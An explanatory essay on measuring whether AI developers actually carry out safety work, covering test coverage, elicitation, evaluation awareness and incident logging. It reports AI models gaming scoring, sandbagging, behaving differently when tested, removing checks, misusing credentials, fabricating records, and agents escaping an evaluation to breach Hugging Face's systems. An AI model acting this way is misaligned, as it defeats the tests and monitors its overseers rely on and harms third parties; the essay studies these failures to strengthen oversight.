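# Using process indicators to verify AI developers' safety practices, and how the indicators get gamed

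## What is a process indicator, and what can it show about safety work?

A process indicator is a measurable sign that safety work is being done. In artificial intelligence, a simple one is the share of model releases that a developer tested before launch for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to assist a cyberattack. Others are the number of incidents staff logged and the amount of computing power used for safety research. These figures measure activity, whereas an outcome indicator measures the results the activity is meant to affect, such as how many attacks a model helped people carry out.

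Outsiders want figures like these because they can see very little of the work itself. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Legislators have started to build on these documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to a million dollars when a company violates its own. But a framework only describes what a company promises to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades all twelve as written, and acknowledges that a company with good safety practices may score below one with worse practices and a better written framework. Figures on what each company actually did could in principle reveal the difference.

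### Structure, process and outcome

The vocabulary comes from health care, where the physician Avedis Donabedian introduced it in a 1966 article. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005, a reprint) describes three things an assessor can look at. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. Process is the care itself, for instance whether the doctor took a full history and whether the diagnosis justified the operation. Outcome is what happened to the patient.

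For pre-launch testing, structure would be the existence of a test team, its budget and a written rule that it must test every model. Process is the share of releases the team tested. Outcome is whether the models later caused harm. These are easy to confuse. A company that announces a new safety team has told the public about structure, but not about how often the team tests models before launch.

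Donabedian liked structure because it was concrete and easy to observe, but he warned that its connection to process and outcome was often not well established. In a New York City study he reviewed, hospital accreditation, earned mainly by meeting organisational standards, had no independent relation to the quality of care. His case for studying process was fairly modest. The assessor checks whether doctors applied what medicine currently considers good care, and sets aside how much medicine can achieve.

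The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of industrialised countries, makes nearly the same distinction for chemical accidents in its *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators* (2008). Alongside outcome indicators, it describes "activities indicators", which help an organisation check whether it is taking the actions "believed necessary to lower risks". The word "believed" matters because someone still has to show that the actions work.

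### Why not just count the harms?

Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of medical care, but he had several reservations about relying on them. Many things besides the doctor affect what happens to a patient. Some results take decades to appear, which is too late for an assessor who needs an answer now. And a bad aggregate result doesn't show where the fault lies. These reservations largely apply to AI too, which is why process indicators such as test counts are useful even though what matters is whether models hurt people.

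The bigger problem is that the harms safety frameworks address, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, are rare, and nobody wants to see even one. The OECD describes the same problem at chemical plants, where significant accidents are relatively rare and have mixed technical, organisational and human causes, so reviewing past accidents generally can't establish which precautions are working.

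A clean record is limited evidence of safety, and the limit can be calculated. Surgeons ran into this limit when they began to report series of operations without a single death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the "rule of three", a formula from the statistician Hanley. If an event has not happened in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

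The derivation is short. If each case carries a probability $p$ of disaster, the chance of getting through $n$ cases without one is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. If a developer has had 100 deployments and no serious event, the true rate could still be about 3%, or one serious event in every 33 deployments. A developer with that rate would get through 100 deployments without a serious event about one time in twenty.

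This is far from the standards of a mature industry such as aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one per 114,155 plane years. A manufacturer could not certify a new aircraft to this standard from its accident record alone, because by the rule of three it would need about three billion flight hours, or some 342,000 plane years, without a catastrophe.

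The rule is probably too generous for AI, because it assumes that every case carries the same risk and that the cases are independent. A developer's hundredth deployment may involve a far more capable model than its tenth, in which case ninety launches of weaker models without incident are poor evidence about it. The rule can also make the risk look too high, because it gives an upper limit, which people tend to treat as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means using whatever else is known about the risk and stating the remaining uncertainty in full. What a developer does before launch is this kind of information, provided it is actually known.

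### From figure to practice, from practice to risk

A reader who sees "we tested 100% of our releases" and concludes that the company's models are safer has made two inferences. The first is that the company did test every release, in a sense of "test" that the reader would accept. The second is that this kind of testing makes a harmful launch less likely.

Medicine has plenty of experience with inferring practice from indirect evidence. Most studies of care relied on clinical records, and Donabedian reported a long argument over whether an assessor who reads them is "rating the record or the care provided". Lembcke had competent judges re-examine the evidence behind diagnostic reports. At one hospital, the pathologist had reported a certain abnormality of the uterus in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from one procedure, but the true incidence was between 5 and 8%. Researchers in Michigan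 found a smaller discrepancy when they supplemented the records of hospital stays by interviewing the physicians. They changed their verdict on whether the admission or its length was necessary in 12.6% of cases. But Morehead complained that interviews forced the surveyor to choose between believing a doctor who said the care was optimal and deciding that the doctor's statements were untrue.

Even when every log is genuine, a safety practice may fail to reduce risk. Suppose a developer tested all ten of its models. The testers may have put too little effort into drawing out what the models can do, or tested for help with cyberattacks when the danger lay in biology. The results may also have arrived after managers had settled the launch date. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can define capability thresholds, as a good framework should, but set them so high that a dangerous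 model falls below them. A company can also hire outside auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

Donabedian described medical care as a chain in which each event is the goal of the one before it and a necessary condition for the one after. Each link needs its own evidence, and confidence falls with each further link. In pre-launch testing, the chain might be that the test reveals the dangerous ability, the testers report it plainly, management delays the launch or adds a safeguard, and the safeguard holds. If an observer gives each link an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has a probability of $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The 80% is invented, but it isn't pessimistic.

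Researchers don't agree on how strong these links are in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes the lack of a stable scientific consensus and sorts the field's unsolved problems partly by whether experts disagree on what to do or agreed practices aren't carried out. Process indicators are well suited to the second kind of problem, because they can help show whether a company follows an accepted practice. Where experts disagree, a company may score 100% on an indicator by diligently running the wrong test.

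The figure still has some value. Donabedian allowed that conformity to accepted standards has a "conditional or interim validity" while better evidence is missing. Even imperfect tests give a company some chance of discovering that its model is dangerous before its customers do.

### How much should a reported figure move an outsider?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the step from figure to practice more exact. Take an outsider who thinks it equally likely that a developer is careful, in the sense that it seriously tests its models before launch, or careless. The developer reports that it tested 100% of its releases. Assume that 95% of careful developers would report this, and that 60% of careless ones would too, perhaps because they ran a quick test and counted it. (These numbers are only for illustration; nobody has measured the real ones.)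 Then

$$P(\text{careful}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times 0.5} \approx 0.61$$

Even with a perfect score, the report raises the outsider's estimate only from 50% to about 61%. There is also reason to expect careless developers to produce such reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that companies have strong incentives to comply superficially because pausing development costs so much.

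If an independent assessor compares the company's list of launches with its test logs, and only 10% of careless developers could get the same report past the assessor, the 0.60 in the formula becomes 0.10 and the answer rises to about 90%. The reported figure and the assumptions about careful developers are unchanged, so the gain comes entirely from making the report harder for a careless company to produce. A more suspicious outsider, who starts at 20%, would end at about 28% without the check and 70% with it.

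A missing report is also informative, and in this example more so than an unchecked report. If 5% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones fail to report full coverage, a missing report lowers the outsider's probability that a developer is careful from 50% to about 11%. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally describe the model's tests, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. However, Donabedian quotes a study of general practitioners which found that poor records are compatible with good or even excellent care. If bad paperwork meant that 40% of careful developers also failed to report full coverage, a missing report would carry no information.

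A company can make up for a lack of checking by publishing more figures only if those figures are independent of one another. Donabedian hoped that several well-chosen measures might work like borings in a geological survey, each revealing a part from which one can reconstruct the whole. On the numbers above, five independent unchecked reports would together be worth about as much as one checked report, because each unchecked report multiplies the odds by roughly 1.6 and the checked one multiplies them by 9.5. Five figures from the same company, under the same pressure to look good, are worth closer to one unchecked report than to five independent ones.

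The 60% isn't fixed, either. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people use it as a target. If a contract or a licence comes to depend on reporting full coverage, more of the careless developers will find a way to report it. Once 95% of them do, readers can no longer use the report to tell them from the careful ones.

### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

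Checking a reported figure makes it stronger evidence of what a developer does. Drawing conclusions about risk from that practice also requires a stated reason why the safeguards are adequate for the danger involved. Campos and colleagues borrow a method for giving that reason from older high-risk industries.

In this approach, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. Because that level can't be measured directly, the developer translates it into two kinds of measurable proxy. A key risk indicator tracks the level of risk, and is usually a score for what the model can do. A key control indicator tracks how well a safeguard works, for example by counting how many users per month get around the model's restrictions. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If the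 developer can't meet the control threshold, development stops until it can.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a company wants to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of 500 million dollars below 1%. If its model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must protect the model against theft at a grade called security level 3. Any two of the tolerance (1%), the risk threshold (a score of 60%) and the control threshold (security level 3) determine the third. A developer that tolerates less risk must either require stronger protection at a score of 60% or require level 3 at a lower score.

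The difficulty is where to get the numbers. The proposal is to put structured rounds of questions to experts, such as which task a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would at least have a real-world meaning, which most AI benchmarks lack. The proposal acknowledges that drawing such quantitative links remains hard with current methods, and the published frameworks have made little progress. In the grading by Stelling and colleagues, no company exceeded 28% on the part that covers tolerances and thresholds.

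The Cybench score describes a model and the rate of successful circumvention describes a safeguard, so neither directly records a developer's work. The if-then rule does, however, generate process indicators that are more informative than a count of tests. Examples are the share of its models on which a developer measured the risk indicator on schedule, and the share of threshold crossings in which it met the control target before launch. The second covers the decision as well as the test, so a company can't score well on it by testing diligently and ignoring the results. It is still only as good as the risk model used to set the thresholds.

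### What an indicator has to specify

An accurate figure can still mislead if nobody has defined what it counts. Suppose a developer releases four major models and six smaller updates in a year, and uses two more models only internally. It tests all four major models and two of the updates. Its coverage, meaning the share of all cases in which it applied the practice, is 100% if only major models count, 60% if updates count as well, and 50% if internal models do too. The internal models matter because SB-53 requires frameworks to cover internal use.

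For Donabedian, the first problem of sampling was that the assessor must say precisely which cases the result describes. He also found it hard to define where a case begins and ends. A hospital admission is a natural unit, but a patient who visits a doctor's office may keep coming back indefinitely, so researchers had to choose an arbitrary cutoff. One group counted the first visit plus fourteen days, and another counted the four weeks after the initial examination. A model that its developer keeps updating after launch is more like the office patient's care, because it has no natural endpoint.

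A usable indicator therefore needs at least the following parts, here filled in for pre-launch testing.

| Part | Example for the share of releases tested before launch |
|---|---|
| Numerator | Releases on which staff completed the full set of dangerous-capability tests before launch |
| Denominator | Every new model and every update above a stated size, including models for internal use |
| Period | All launches from 1 January to 30 June |
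| Definitions | What counts as a release, as a completed test and as the moment of launch |
| Evidence | Dated test logs that an assessor can match against the list of launches |
| Responsible person | A named senior manager who signs the figure and answers for errors |

What a process indicator shows depends mostly on how its terms are defined, and the definitions are the easiest part to leave vague. "Tested" might mean a week of expert effort or an automated script that ran overnight, and the reported percentage would look the same. Changing a definition between two periods can also raise the figure when practice hasn't changed, so a company that revises a definition should recalculate the earlier figures or say that it hasn't.

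The choice of responsible person matters because that person may have a conflict of interest. Campos and colleagues want every risk to have a named owner who manages it, and they want a separate senior executive to challenge the owners and make no risk decisions. They separate the roles to avoid conflicts of interest. By the same reasoning, the manager who signs the testing figure should not be the one whose launch date depends on it.

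## What do evaluation counts show about how well models are tested?

The number of evaluations a developer ran is the simplest figure it can report about its testing. A high count shows that the developer has the staff, software and computing power to test its models, and that it used them. The count is weak evidence of how hard the testers looked, and it depends on what the developer counts as one evaluation. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in summer 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real computer systems. Irregular, a company that supplies test environments, later found that the same fault in one evaluation scenario had caused the incidents its customers had disclosed. A developer could count such a scenario once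 or count every run of it, and a mistake in the set-up can affect all the runs.

### Fifty shallow tests or four deep ones

Suppose a team has 100 staff-hours to look for one serious flaw. It can run 50 shallow tests of two hours each, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw. Or it can run 4 deep tests of 25 hours each, with a 15% chance per test. (The percentages are only for illustration.) A plan fails only if every test in it misses, so

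$$P(\text{shallow plan finds it}) = 1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

$$P(\text{deep plan finds it}) = 1 - 0.85^{4} \approx 48\%$$

The deep plan is more than twice as likely to succeed as the shallow plan, but its evaluation count is 4, compared with 50 for the shallow plan. The team would need about 130 shallow tests, or 260 staff-hours, to match the deep plan's chance of success. If outsiders judge a developer by its evaluation count, the developer has a reason to move hours out of deep testing.

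The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which overstates both plans' chances of finding the flaw. Fifty tests written from one template may all miss the same thing, so the fiftieth adds almost nothing. Deep tests can overlap too. If all four followed the same line of investigation and succeeded or failed together, the deep plan would find the flaw only 15% of the time, less often than fifty independent shallow tests would.

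Shallow tests cannot detect some flaws at all. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* covers a November 2026 research paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may answer the first question properly and give harmful information later in the conversation. A single-question test has no chance of catching that failure, so running 5,000 of them would do no better than running 50.

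Shallow tests are still useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tasks alongside monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that the fixed sets let a developer compare models and notice when a new one has got worse. In the audits, AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. OpenAI says these audits caught models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, or fabricated records without telling the user. This is decent evidence that deep testing finds serious problems, although it doesn't establish that the fixed tests would have missed them.

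A developer can also run both shallow and deep tests by automating most of the shallow ones and saving staff-hours for the deep ones. An outsider would learn more from the count if the developer split it by type of test and reported the staff-hours spent on each type.

### Coverage of releases and coverage of risks

Coverage fixes one weakness of a raw count, because a developer can't raise it by testing the same model repeatedly. But coverage could mean the share of relevant risks tested for as well as the share of releases tested.

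A developer with ten releases and four risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated AI research and manipulation, has 40 combinations of release and risk to test. If it tests every release for cyberattacks and nothing else, it has covered 100% of its releases but only 25% of the combinations. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute criticized a similar gap at xAI, which had no data on AI research, and gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment. Even full coverage would show only that someone ran some test for each combination. The developer also draws up the list of risks, so it can leave out the one it finds hardest to test.

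Evaluation counts can also miss changes in risk over time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an approach in which testers return to a model whenever the risk may have grown. Triggers include a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks, whether in training or in use, and a significant change to the system around the model, such as a connection to web search. Progress elsewhere is another trigger. For instance, if an outside group releases software that lets users get more out of an existing model, the model may become more dangerous although its developer has changed nothing. A developer that tests once before each launch can report 100% coverage and miss all of these events. The share of such events that led to a new test within, say, 30 days would be a harder figure to satisfy.

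### Testing time, and the dispute of April 2025

The number of days testers get is easy to understand and fairly easy to check against emails and access logs. Outside testers have had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days, and some have had less than a week. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again.

A generous schedule shows that managers allowed time for testing, but not how much testing the testers did. Two testers have 40 working days between them in four weeks, while ten testers have 50 in one week. Testers may also spend much of the period waiting for access, or examining an early version that differs from the one customers will use.

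Managers have an obvious reason to keep the period short. Apollo Research, in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), points out that tests before launch need the final or nearly final model, so every day of testing is a day's delay. (Apollo is an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.)

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, after allowing several months in the past. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

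OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, since the schedule should shrink if software does in a night what used to take people three weeks. But automation mainly speeds up tests that can be specified beforehand, and a discovery two months in sounds more like the result of people following up something odd. To settle which side was right, one would need to know how many hours experts spent on each model before and after the change, not just the number of days.

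At least one outside group had more than a few days. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had three weeks with OpenAI's model o3 before its release that month, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR found that the model tried to manipulate the scoring in roughly 1 to 2% of test cases. Three weeks was long enough to find something important, but we don't know what METR would have found with three more.

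### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It matters especially in dangerous-capability evaluations because they reverse the developer's usual incentive. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks and will work to get them. But when the test is whether a model can help build a weapon, a low score clears the model for launch, so weak elicitation produces the result the developer wants.

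A developer can report how many staff-hours it spent on elicitation, how many methods it tried, and whether testers had a version of the model without its trained refusals. High values show that people made an attempt, but it may have been a poor one. If testers spend 200 hours on a version that declines most dangerous questions, they will have measured its willingness to answer and may record its refusals as inability.

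A better check is to have a second team repeat the test with more time. If the score rises from 20% to 50%, the first result was far below what the model can do. If the score barely changes, that is some evidence that the first result was sound, unless both teams overlooked the same technique. High scores need checking too. Some of o3's attempts to manipulate the scoring would have given it credit for work it hadn't done, so somebody has to read what the model did as well as record the result.

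The problem persists with newer models. A 2026 assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview concluded that it would probably have detected coherent misalignment, meaning that the model consistently pursued goals its developer didn't intend. A critic at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed, but largely because of prior beliefs about such models. The critic found the experimental evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't evade monitoring fairly weak, because the testers had plausibly failed to draw out everything the model could do. An indicator that records only "capability test completed, threshold not reached" would hide this disagreement.

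### What outside testers get to see

Developers can also report how many outside organisations tested a model. A high number shows that they were willing to allow outside testing, and it makes a wholly invented result less likely. The number alone is a weak guide to the quality of the testing, because five groups that can only question a finished product may learn less than one group with access to the training records and the developer's own test results. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

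Developers can reasonably reply that this information is valuable, and that each outsider who holds it is another way for it to reach a competitor or an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues that outside assessments can complement internal testing but don't replace it, because a developer's own teams know their systems far better. The Irregular case gives this argument some support, since an outside specialist supplied the faulty environment. The Forum also accepts that outsiders bring independence and expertise that a developer may lack, particularly in highly specialised or classified areas. A useful indicator would therefore record the number of testers, the kind of access they had, and whether they could publish what they found.

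### Results that come late

Developers usually report their test results in a model card, which some call a system card. Anyone can check whether the card appeared on launch day by comparing two dates, which makes this one of the easiest indicators to verify.

Several developers released models in 2025 without publishing a model card or system card at launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published the model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first version was an experimental release. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said that it wasn't a frontier model and wouldn't get one. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after launch. Google and OpenAI were in effect disputing which releases should be counted. If publicly available "experimental" versions and models below the frontier are excluded, neither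 company missed a card, though people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks may have considered it released.

A model card published on time shows that the developer had written up some results by launch, but not that the results came early enough to influence the launch. The time between the final test results and the release decision would be more informative, though outsiders can't see it.

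The record for 2026 looks better in some respects. Apollo Research wrote in July that outside testing before release, whose future had been uncertain two years earlier, had largely become standard practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is a marked change from the pressure described in April 2025. However, both organisations have a stake in the practices they describe, and neither statement gives the number of testing days for each model, so it is unclear whether testers of a typical 2026 release had longer than the testers of o3.

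### Testing only the final version

A developer can have high figures on all of these counts while testing only one version of each model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is the wrong time to test. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testers can't learn that from the model alone.

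Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says, correctly, that the problem arose much earlier in development than final testing. A test scheduled for the weeks before launch can't prevent something that happens months earlier, but outsiders working inside the company might not have prevented the incident either.

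Apollo's July essay argues, more speculatively, that testing intermediate versions of a model could reveal scheming that tests of the final version would miss. A scheming model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer. Apollo reasons that such a model escapes detection only if it avoids visible misbehaviour while people are watching and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do unobserved. A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but fail to meet one of them halfway through, when testers would have a chance of catching it. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a model arise outside experiments.

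A dangerous model can also pass its tests without any scheming. When a developer sees bad behaviour in training, it changes the training and tries again. Each correction may be sensible, but Apollo worries that many rounds of this select for models that look good on whatever the developer observes. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. If a developer produces ten dangerous versions and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The published result would look the same whether the model passed on its first attempt or its tenth, so the developer should publish the number of attempts with it.

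Apollo proposes that outsiders assess the training run. They could test intermediate versions, inspect the training data, or review a log of what the developer noticed and how it responded. Apollo expects developers to find it much easier to share the log than to open their training data. It admits that nobody yet knows how much of this corrective retraining is too much. The assessment could take place during training, so unlike tests before launch, it needn't delay the release. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in recommending them. In November it announced a four-month trial inside OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

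OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. It says it now evaluates both models and safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The share of stages with a completed review is a sensible process indicator, but a company could score 100% even if its reviews never stopped a model. The company should therefore also report how often a review delayed a model or sent it back.

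### When the model recognises the test

Even a deep, early and well-staffed test can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. To measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from evaluations and half from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The Decoder reported that models could often tell the difference. By March 2026, OpenAI had written that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

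The same problem affects capability tests. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, warns that a model could "sandbag" a dangerous-capability test by deliberately underperforming. This would look just like weak elicitation, and both would give the developer a reassuringly low score.

A model's awareness of being tested can make it look safer than it is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that a model engaged in more covert misbehaviour when researchers reduced this awareness, and less when they increased it.

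By contrast, all six models in a study that OpenAI published in November 2026 were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the models' test results with their behaviour in roughly comparable cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test concerned respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions, presumably because a genuine warning then looked like a trick. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and that six models is a small sample.

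A simple model shows how the two findings fit together. Let $a$ be the share of test cases in which a model believes it is in a test, and $b$ the share of real cases in which it believes this. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes this and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. The rate in testing is $a m_1 + (1-a) m_0$, the rate in real use is $b m_1 + (1-b) m_0$, and subtracting gives

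$$\text{test rate} - \text{real rate} = (a-b)(m_1-m_0)$$

For example, a model might suspect a test in $a = 70\%$ of tests and $b = 15\%$ of real use, which are near the middle of OpenAI's ranges. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't, testers will see a rate of 2.2% and users will get 4.4%. If it misbehaves 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% when it doesn't, testers will see 3.8% and users will get 1.6%. The size of the error depends partly on how recognisable the test is, and its direction depends on whether suspicion makes the model misbehave less or more. An outsider who doesn't know how suspicion affects the model can't correct a published pass rate even roughly.

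Developers can't fully measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can count the cases where it mentions the test in its written reasoning, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic thinks its models may notice evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe.

OpenAI says that each generation of its models detects tests more easily, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. This makes fixed tests less useful for comparing models over time, which is their main advantage. If two successive models both pass 98% of the same test, the second result may be weaker evidence than the first.

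Policy researchers have suggested partial responses. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to humans, giving outside evaluators standard access, and strengthening the safeguards that apply after release. A developer could also publish the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, as OpenAI did for its six models. But the developer needs records of real use, so it can calculate the gap only after people have started using the model, and only for behaviour common enough to appear in those records.

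## Does a low number of logged incidents mean a developer is safe?

A low number of logged incidents is weak evidence that a developer is safe unless someone knows how many incidents the developer missed. A short log may mean that little went wrong, but a developer that hardly monitors its models will also have a short log.

### Why the count is ambiguous

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as an incident any event that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have done so. (If it could have caused harm but didn't, it is a near miss.) An incident enters a developer's log only if someone detects it and someone then reports it:

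$$\text{logged} = \text{true incidents} \times P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{detected})$$

Suppose developer A has 100 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and logs 90% of those it detects. Developer B has 300 incidents, detects 20% of them and logs half of those it detects.

$$A:\; 100 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 72 \qquad\qquad B:\; 300 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 30$$

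Company B had three times as many incidents as Company A but logged fewer than half as many. A regulator who ranked the two by their logs would put pressure on A instead of B.

The count can also mislead about a single company over time. Suppose B installs better monitoring, which raises its detection rate to 80%, and fixes enough problems to halve its incidents to 150. It will now log $150 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 = 60$ incidents, twice as many as before, even though it has become safer.

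The number of incidents also depends on how much a developer uses its models. A company that runs ten times as many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) as its rival will probably have more incidents even if each agent is equally safe, so the log should include a measure of use, such as hours of agent activity. The three cases Anthropic found in its 141,000 cybersecurity test runs come to about one in 47,000. That rate is more informative than the count alone, but it covers only that kind of test.

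The definition of an incident can also greatly change the count, and Wei and Heim found no agreed definition for AI as of July 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. A developer could log this as one incident, 17,000 or none. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, and OpenAI later said it hadn't amounted to a security incident. By this account, the episode stayed out of public view because of a decision about what to report, not a failure to detect it.

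### Staging incidents to find the true number

An assessor can estimate how many incidents are missing from a log by staging some. The assessor arranges a known number of harmless imitations inside a closed environment, mixes them in with ordinary activity, and counts how many end up in the log. The share that the developer logs is an estimate of the two probabilities in the formula multiplied together, so

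$$\text{estimated true incidents} = \frac{\text{real incidents logged}}{\text{share of staged incidents logged}}$$

If A logs 36 of 50 staged incidents and B logs 5 of 50, the estimates return to the true numbers:

$$A:\; \frac{72}{36/50} = 100 \qquad\qquad B:\; \frac{30}{5/50} = 300$$

Fifty staged incidents give only a rough estimate of a developer's logging rate. B logged 5 of its 50, so the 95% confidence interval for its true logging rate is about 3% to 22%, which implies roughly 140 to 900 incidents. A's estimated range is much narrower, at about 86 to 125 incidents. The assessor could therefore be confident that B had more incidents than A, but not that it had three times as many.

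The exercise is more useful if the assessor also looks at the monitoring system's alerts. On the numbers above, A's monitoring would catch about 40 of the 50 staged incidents and its staff would log 36 of those, while B's would catch about 10 and its staff would log 5. B then knows that it has both a monitoring problem and a reporting problem, neither of which the log alone would have shown.

This method assumes that staged and real incidents are equally likely to be found, and equally likely to be logged once found. If B catches staged incidents twice as often as real ones, the method will estimate 300 incidents when B had 600. It probably tends to underestimate, because the people who design staged incidents will think of the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitoring already looks for. The conditions for reporting are even harder to imitate. An employee who suspects a drill has good reason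 to log it and nothing to fear, whereas logging a real incident may embarrass a colleague or delay a launch. Staged incidents therefore test monitoring better than they test honest reporting, unless staff can't tell them from real ones.

OpenAI has done something similar with a single incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company simulated the events that led to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and ran its upgraded monitoring on them. It concluded that the system could have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but engineers who upgrade a system after an incident will naturally make sure it catches that incident, so the replay is weak evidence that it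 would catch the next one. A real case from September is better evidence. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But this is only one incident, and we know about it because the system caught it.

### Better indicators than the count

**Time from event to detection** is how long a developer takes to notice an incident after it starts. It directly affects safety because a developer can't stop an incident it hasn't noticed. It also depends less on the number of incidents, so a company can't improve it just by logging fewer of them at random.

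Average detection time covers only the incidents that somebody eventually found. Suppose a developer detects ten incidents after one day each, for an average of one day. It then searches its old records and discovers five more, each 90 days old. The average rises to $(10 \times 1 + 5 \times 90)/15 \approx 31$ days, even though the developer was right to search. A developer that never searched could keep reporting an average of one day. Developers should therefore state how they found each incident and report separate averages for live monitoring and later reviews.

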